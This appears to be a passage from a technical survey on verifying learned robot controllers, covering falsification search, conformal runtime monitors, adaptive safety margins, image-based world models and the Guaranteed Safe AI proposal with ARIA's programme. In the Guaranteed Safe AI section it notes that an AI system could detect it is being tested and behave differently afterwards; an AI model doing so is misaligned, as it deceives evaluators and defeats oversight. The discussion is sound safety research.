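3. Fit a short formula to the network, so that an optimiser can compute exact derivatives quickly.
4. Find the input with the lowest predicted STL score and run it on the system.
5. If the real score is negative, report the violation. Otherwise, add the recording to the data and return to step 2.

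The test system was a simulated magnet that floats above a coil, with a neural network controller that moves it to a requested height. The search varied the requested height over time. Kötz and colleagues repeated each search ten times, with at most ten rounds per search, and compared the results with those of tools in a 2024 competition. FReaK, which also learns a model, was the strongest of these:

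| Requirement | New method: violations found | Average experiments | FReaK: violations found | Average experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle within two seconds, 3% tolerance | 10 of 10 | 3.0 | 10 of 10 | 2.0 |
| Settle within two seconds, 4% tolerance | 10 of 10 | 2.4 | 10 of 10 | 30.9 |
| Detailed behaviour over the first three seconds | 6 of 10 | 4.8 | 10 of 10 | 192.3 |

The FReaK figures are for the category in which tools could choose any input signal. The new method needed far fewer experiments on two of the three requirements, but it failed to find a violation of the third in four of its ten searches. Those misses show why an unsuccessful search is weak evidence of safety. The count slightly understates the method's success, however, because Kötz and colleagues left out violations found when the optimiser had not converged, which an engineer would also want to know about.

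Model errors that make synthesis risky do less harm in this search for violations. If the optimiser exploits a model error, it proposes a violation that doesn't occur, which uses up one experiment but yields data where the model was wrong. The method's smooth score is also very approximate (β = 2). In synthesis, that could lead to a bad plan being certified, but here the real run determines whether a violation occurs. In one example, the predicted score was −2.13 and the real score was −2.01.

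Directed runs can't count towards the success bound, because the search picks runs that are likely to fail. Fixing a violation changes the controller, so the engineer needs new random runs to measure its success rate.

### Predicting a violation during a run

Testing ends before the controller goes into use, but conditions can change afterwards. A monitor checks the formula while the system runs. Partway through a run, it often can't yet determine whether the run will satisfy the formula, for example if the robot has avoided O so far but has not reached D. Lindemann and colleagues therefore distinguish ordinary monitors from predictive ones, which forecast the rest of the run and can give an answer sooner.

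Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) built such a monitor in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*. A recurrent network predicts the remaining states, and the monitor computes the STL score of the observed and predicted states together. Conformal prediction then uses earlier runs to estimate a bound on how far the predicted score exceeds the real one. The monitor subtracts this bound from the predicted score and can raise an alarm when the result falls below zero.

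Zhao and colleagues tested their monitor on a simulated Franka arm that had to show a box to a human inspector, move slowly while near the inspector, and put the box down at a target. The monitor used 400 observed time steps to predict the next 516. For the test runs, the range of the box's starting positions was shifted by 1 cm in two directions. They estimated the resulting shift in the prediction errors at 0.051 for this monitor. To keep an 80% guarantee, the monitor therefore uses roughly the 85th percentile of the calibration errors.

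Two other versions bound the individual conditions in the formula, so an operator can see whether the speed limit or the target is at risk. Their estimated shift was 0.076, and their bounds held in more than 80% of test runs. In a simpler example with an aircraft's altitude, the single-score monitor reached its 80% goal only when it accounted for the shift.

As in the method of Hashemi and colleagues, the shift must be smaller than the accepted failure probability, so a shift of 0.051 would rule out a 95% guarantee. An engineer who knew only the starting positions would also have to assume a larger shift. Moving both ranges by 1 cm gives a total variation distance of 0.0975, and moving them by 2.5 cm gives 0.234, which rules out even the 80% guarantee. Zhao and colleagues estimated the smaller figures from 800 runs under each set of conditions, but in practice they treat the shift as a tuning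 parameter.

The experiment also left out runs in which the arm failed to grasp the box, so it doesn't show whether the monitor would predict that kind of failure. The guarantee holds for one chosen moment in the run. If the monitor makes predictions at ten moments, the chances of error can add up.

A simpler monitor can check whether the model error stays within the bound that the certificate assumes. Suppose synthesis allowed for an error of 0.02 m per step, but the oil on the factory floor makes the robot slide 0.05 m towards the keep-out zone at each step. If we ignore noise, comparing the predicted and measured positions after one step is enough to show that the error exceeds the bound. The robot started with 0.1 m of clearance, so it will reach the zone at the end of the next step.

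### Margins that grow after violations

Some controllers adjust their safety margin during operation. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, learn to predict a safety value h, which is negative outside the permitted region, and require the prediction to exceed a margin. The margin covers past prediction errors except for a fraction δ, which changes after every step:

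δ ← δ + γ(α − L)

Here α is the target failure rate and γ sets the speed of adjustment. The loss L is 0 if the margin covered the latest error and 1 if it didn't. If the system also left the permitted region, L is 1 + βρ, where ρ measures the severity and β sets how much it counts.

With α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and β = 5, a covered error raises δ by 0.005 and a harmless miss lowers it by 0.045. A violation of severity 0.8 lowers it by 0.245. If δ was 0.1, the violation makes it negative, and the margin jumps to the largest error the engineer considers possible. If there are no more misses, the margin stays there for about 29 steps, during which the controller may have no permitted input.

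The method works even if the dynamics change over time, because it bounds only the long-run frequency and average cost of violations. Wu and colleagues report fewer and less costly violations than with the standard method, which ignores severity. But the margin grows only after a violation, and a robot that hits a person once in 10,000 steps would still meet a 1% limit on violation frequency.

### Fallback, emergency stops and retraining

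An alarm helps only if the system can still do something safe. A wheeled robot can brake, but a quadcopter can't safely switch off its motors in flight. The system also needs enough time and space to complete this fallback. A robot that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.2 s and brakes at 2 m/s² travels 0.45 m after the alarm before it stops. It would travel farther on the oily floor, so the engineer has to test the fallback under the conditions that trigger it.

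During data collection, Liu and colleagues stop a run when one of their safety functions falls to zero. If zero marks the edge of the safe region, momentum can carry the machine across it, so the function needs a margin. Stopping also leaves a gap in the data, because the recordings end where the model was wrong.

Stopping the system usually violates the reach part of a reach-avoid formula. A cautious monitor can therefore raise the safety rate while lowering the task completion rate. The controller, monitor and fallback form a new controller, so the engineer has to test them together and report both rates.

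Retraining after a failure has a similar drawback. The new data improve the model, but synthesis on the new model can change the strategy anywhere, including where the old controller worked, so the previous test record no longer applies. An engineer who retrains every week and wants to show a success rate of 0.99 each time needs at least 299 new runs a week. Collecting several failures before each update reduces the testing, but the known faults stay in operation for longer, with only the monitor and fallback to guard against them.

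## World models learned from images, and proposals to verify AI systems against them

The controllers described so far read a state made up of named quantities, such as position, heading and speed. A robot with only a camera receives an image instead, and no engineer can write "avoid O" as an inequality over its pixels. One solution is to train a world model made of two networks: an encoder that compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers, and a second network that predicts the next encoding from the current one and the control input. An engineer can plan with this model as with any other learned model, but has to find the regions O and D in the encodings. This adds new ways for a correct proof about the model to fail to hold for the real system.

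### From an image to "avoid O"

If o(k) is the camera image at step k, the model works like this:

z(k) = enc(o(k))

ẑ(k+1) = f̂(ẑ(k), u(k)), starting from ẑ(0) = z(0)

the robot counts as clear of O if c(ẑ(k)) ≥ η

Here c is a detector, usually a small network trained on labelled images, and η is a threshold. Even if a program proves that a plan keeps c(ẑ(k)) at or above η at every step, the real robot avoids O only if the encodings of the real images stay close enough to the predicted ones that the detector gives the same output, and that output is correct.

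The encoder limits what any detector can distinguish. If the oil film on the factory floor doesn't show up in the image, a dry spot and an oily one have the same encoding, so no detector can tell them apart.

An engineer can easily measure a world model's prediction error without labels by encoding the next recorded image and comparing it with the prediction. This error is a distance between encodings, so it has no physical unit. It can also be zero for a useless model, because an encoder that gives every image the same encoding makes the next encoding perfectly predictable. Training usually includes an extra term to prevent this.

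### One rule, measured

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, measured how these errors affect compliance with a simple rule. In their simulation, a robot arm pushes a 9 cm cube across a grid of nine cells, each 13.3 cm wide. The centre cell is off-limits unless a sign turns green. A small network estimates the cube's position from the encoding, and the planner discards every push predicted to put the cube in a forbidden cell.

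The cube stayed out of forbidden cells in 64.7% of 400 runs. With the simulator's true state instead of the predictions, the figure was 93%. The predicted position was off by 3.1 cm on average, and 1% of errors exceeded 19 cm, which is more than a whole cell. A cube in the middle of a cell has about 2 cm to spare on each side, so an average error can put it in a forbidden cell. When the planner treated the cube as 4 cm larger on each side, compliance rose to 88.7%, but that margin is too small to cover the largest errors.

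The position estimates also caused false alarms. Another rule requires the robot to move the cube out of the centre if it ends up there. This rule took effect 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre.

Waldner and colleagues then scored the same runs again under different readings of the rule against the centre cell:

| What counts as entering the cell | Compliance over the whole path | Compliance only when the cube is at rest |
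|---|---|---|
| The cube's centre is inside | 94.8% | 97.8% |
| Any part of the cube is inside | 65.5% | 83.3% |

The planner's images show the cube only at rest, so the right-hand column leaves out what happens between images. An engineer who writes "avoid O" has to choose one of these four meanings before anyone can train or test a detector for it.

The planner's check supports the model claim for each short plan, provided that the position network's output defines what counts as a "forbidden cell". The 64.7% figure shows a large gap between this result and the system claim, even in a simulated world with nine cells and one cube.

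### Tree search towards a goal image

Gao and colleagues' planner solved 29 of 30 block-pushing problems on a real robot. It grows a tree of predicted encodings, starting from the encoding of the current image. At each step it picks a node, predicts the encoding that an action would produce, and adds that encoding as a new node. The search ends when a node lies within a set distance of a goal image's encoding, or when the tree reaches its size limit. The robot then carries out the first few actions and plans again from a new image.

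Tree search helps when the robot must first make moves that bring it no closer to the goal. For example, to push a block back towards its starting side, the arm has to travel around the block before touching it. On ten such problems, the best tree search solved nine and two standard optimisers solved five each, though with so few problems, chance could explain the difference. In simulation, the tree planners matched or exceeded the optimisers' success rates and planned up to 13.8 times faster.

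The planner has no test for O. Gao and colleagues rely on the world model to predict no motion into obstacles. That can work for a wall, which stops the robot in every recording, but not for a keep-out zone the robot can physically enter. The method therefore supports the model claim only for "eventually reach D", and only when the search succeeds. Reaching D here means reaching an encoding close to the goal's, which does not always mean the task is finished. The planner has to explore a minimum number of nodes because otherwise it could count the starting image as close enough and stop immediately.

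For the claim about the system, 29 successes in 30 trials give a 95% lower confidence bound of 0.85 on the success rate for problems like those in the test.

### An adversary inside the world model

A robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate may drop it or flip it over, depending on the spatula's friction, which the camera doesn't show. In a model with named states, an engineer could add friction as a disturbance with known limits, but an encoding learned from images has no entry for friction. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, instead let an adversary change the model's predictions.

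Seo and Bajcsy's world model outputs a probability distribution over the next encoding, which an adversary may replace with a worse one. The replacement must stay close to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the encodings it produces must resemble those in the training data. Seo and Bajcsy set both limits by conformal prediction on whole recorded runs, then train a safety policy and the adversary against each other.

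The requirement to resemble the training data greatly reduces false alarms. In a simulated car task with random drift in position, the method wrongly judged 2.3% of safe states to be unsafe. Without the requirement, it misjudged 75.9% of them, because the adversary found encodings that correspond to nothing the car could do, and a robot that plans against impossible events has few actions it considers safe.

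On the same task, training against the adversary lowered the failure rate from 21.8% to 2.1%, and with the real egg it lowered the rate from 44% to 13%. In another test, the robot used the pessimistic predictions to choose among eight proposed movements, and its success rate rose from 35% to 70%, with 20 trials for each method. A simulated block-pouring task is more relevant to model error, because Seo and Bajcsy fixed all the physical parameters, which left the images and the model as the sources of uncertainty. The failure rate on that task fell from 39% with an ordinary safety filter to 18%.

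Seo and Bajcsy don't prove either claim. The safety policy comes from approximate training that may not find the best response, and the two limits on the adversary are enforced through penalties, so it can sometimes exceed them. The calibration holds on average for runs like the recorded ones, and they warn that its coverage may weaken as the adversary steers predictions away from those runs. They also point out that the adversary can't produce outcomes that the model never learned to represent. If no training run contained a slippery spatula, planning against the worst case would not account for one.

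### "Pixels to Proofs"

In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) come closest to a guarantee about the real system. They measure the prediction error on held-out transitions and use it to calibrate an error region whose shape depends on the encoding and the input. As in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, the planner surrounds its path with a tube that allows for these errors, but here the path consists of predicted encodings. The whole tube must pass the detector and stay within the region covered by the calibration data.

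Under their theorem, the encodings of the real images stay in the tube for the whole plan with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem assumes that errors under the new controller are distributed like the calibration errors, which tends not to hold for new controllers. Nath and colleagues try to satisfy this assumption by collecting calibration runs with varied starts and goals. The tube comes from a linear approximation of the network around the plan, and the theorem as stated has no term for the approximation error.

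Since the errors come from recorded transitions, this claim applies to the real system, but it covers only the system's encodings. To conclude that the robot avoids O, the engineer also needs the detector to be right. Nath and colleagues calibrate the detector's threshold separately, on images that show violations, and its chance of failure adds to the tube's. That calibration holds only on average over single images, and the planner searches for states that pass the detector, so it may find exactly the violations the detector misses.

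They tested the planner on three simulated tasks, with 35 runs each:

| Task | Constraint | Safe runs | Safe runs without the tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm | keep one joint within a range | 100% | 100% |
| Moving a cube | keep the gripper below 9 cm | 94.3% | 30.6% |
| Two arms holding a rope | avoid an obstacle | 100% | 69.4% |

The planner without the tube used the same world model and detector, so the table is good evidence that the margin for prediction error prevents violations. There are too few runs to confirm a high guaranteed probability of safety. Even 35 safe runs out of 35 give a 95% lower confidence bound of 0.92, and the cube's 33 out of 35 give 0.83. Nath and colleagues also moved a rope with real arms, but that test used the planner without safety constraints, so it provides no evidence about safety on hardware.

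### Temporal logic over encodings

These planners handle a goal and a constraint. For longer formulas, the engineer needs a detector for every label. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the engineer supplies reference images instead of training detectors. A label such as "the gripper holds the block" is true when the current encoding lies within a threshold distance of a reference image's encoding. The usual temporal-logic operators then combine the labels into formulas.

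Such formulas also have a robustness score, the threshold minus the distance. With a threshold of 0.409 and distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427 over four steps, "always close to the reference image" has a score of about −0.02. An engineer can't tell from this score how far the robot is from a violation, as they could from a score in metres.

On a simulated car, the labels agreed with the true state at more than 96% of time steps. When a label is rarely true, agreement can be high even if the monitor is poor, so Kapoor and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of true events the monitor finds with the share of its reports that are correct. F1 was between 0.80 and 0.85 on the car and 0.813 on recordings of real robots, where the monitor got the order of events right in four of five episodes. On a simulated block-sorting task, F1 was only 0.593.

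Conformal calibration of the threshold raised the share of true arrivals that the monitor detected from 0.83 to 0.93, but lowered the share of its reports that were correct from 0.87 to 0.79. That suits a label in "avoid O", where a missed violation is worse than a false alarm, but not one in "eventually reach D", where more than a fifth of the reported arrivals would be false. An engineer therefore has to set the threshold according to how the formula uses the label.

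The method checks runs as they happen and doesn't synthesise a controller or predict the future. Its verdict is evidence about one real run, and is only as reliable as the labels.

True-or-false labels such as "the light is on" are hard to plan with, because every trajectory that leaves the light off gets the same score, whether the arm barely misses the switch or moves away from it. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026) therefore train a network to predict which labels will hold after the next change, given a short movement. An automaton for the formula then ranks the proposed movements by how much progress they are likely to bring. Training doesn't use the formula, so the robot can follow new formulas without retraining. The ranking is a way to choose actions and doesn't establish the model claim or the system claim.

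### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to apply the same pattern of model, specification and proof to AI systems in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of highly capable or safety-critical AI should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. It has to represent both risks with known probabilities and uncertainty to which nobody can assign a probability.
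- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Ideally, it reflects levels of risk that society has chosen by deliberation.
- A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof that covers all inputs or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. If neither is available, it can be an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computation.

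Synthesis on a finite abstraction is a small example of this pattern. The network is the world model, the temporal-logic formula is the specification, and worst-case value iteration is the verifier. But Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to cover every future effect that matters for safety, and to be conservative where feasible. The car model of Adams and colleagues would not meet this requirement because it leaves out the model error.

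The specification is also much harder to write for a general AI system than for a car. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a rule that an AI should never take an action that harms a human. Turning this rule into a formula requires formal definitions of harm and causation. They acknowledge that neither is easy to define, although theoretical proposals exist.

They argue for proof largely because testing is limited. A car that drives a million miles without intervention, they write, probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles, but that rate could change if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars. A million miles without a failure gives only 63% confidence that the rate is below one per million miles, and the 95% upper limit is three per million. An AI system could also detect that it is being tested and behave differently afterwards. A proof over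 all inputs would rule this out within the world model, which no number of test runs can do.

### Can anyone show that the world model is right?

The certificate proves a claim about the world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge by including the words "with respect to the world model" in their definition. The obvious objection is that nobody can show such a model to be faithful in an open setting, such as an AI system that advises millions of people. Finite data always fit more than one system, and the methods for ruling out the others require a smoothness limit, a prior, or test cases that resemble future ones. An engineer can at least argue about these assumptions for a factory robot, but it isn't clear what the state variables would be for the effects of advice on a society, or over what distance the response should count as smooth.

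One reply is to make the world model conservative, so that it allows for more than will happen. As with widening every enclosure by e, someone still has to justify the claim that the wider model contains the real world, and if the model allows for too much, no useful action passes verification. For example, an adviser whose model allows any reader to misuse any answer could not give any answer. The definition also permits a set or distribution of world models, but this helps only if one of them is close enough to the truth.

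Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that testing needs strong assumptions, above all that the test inputs resemble those in use. This is a fair objection to rejecting proofs while trusting tests. A certificate's assumptions are written down, so others can examine them, but tests involve the real system and can reveal effects that nobody thought to model.

Another reply is to begin with narrow domains, where a model has less to cover. Narrowing the domain makes the problem easier but doesn't solve it, as the nine-cell grid of Waldner and colleagues shows. The approach works best for systems built to follow written rules. A program's source code largely determines its behavior, so a model of the program can be nearly exact, apart from faults in the compiler and the hardware.

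As a further safeguard, a monitor can check whether observations still match the world model and hand control to a backup controller if they don't. The developer can try to certify the main controller, monitor and backup together. As with a robot, this works only if the alarm comes early enough and the backup is safe. A monitor that uses the same encoder as the planner can miss the same things.

### The UK programme in 2026

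The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public research funder, has run a programme on this idea since 2024, at first under Dalrymple. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper".

The programme has since changed its priorities. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It has also moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools for formal modelling and proof. ARIA (2025) explained in an interview that the programme's leaders expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive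 soon without their help. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight new projects with £22 million in funding will test whether AI can help prove properties of production-grade software and hardware.

Ammann still includes the physical world in the programme's aims, with energy grids, transport and medical devices among the possible applications. The planned tools would handle continuous and random systems, probabilistic temporal-logic specifications, and certificates such as barrier functions. They would also check during operation whether observations fit the model. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. For scientific models of climate or epidemics, where the causes are uncertain, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. The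 programme is due to end in late 2027.
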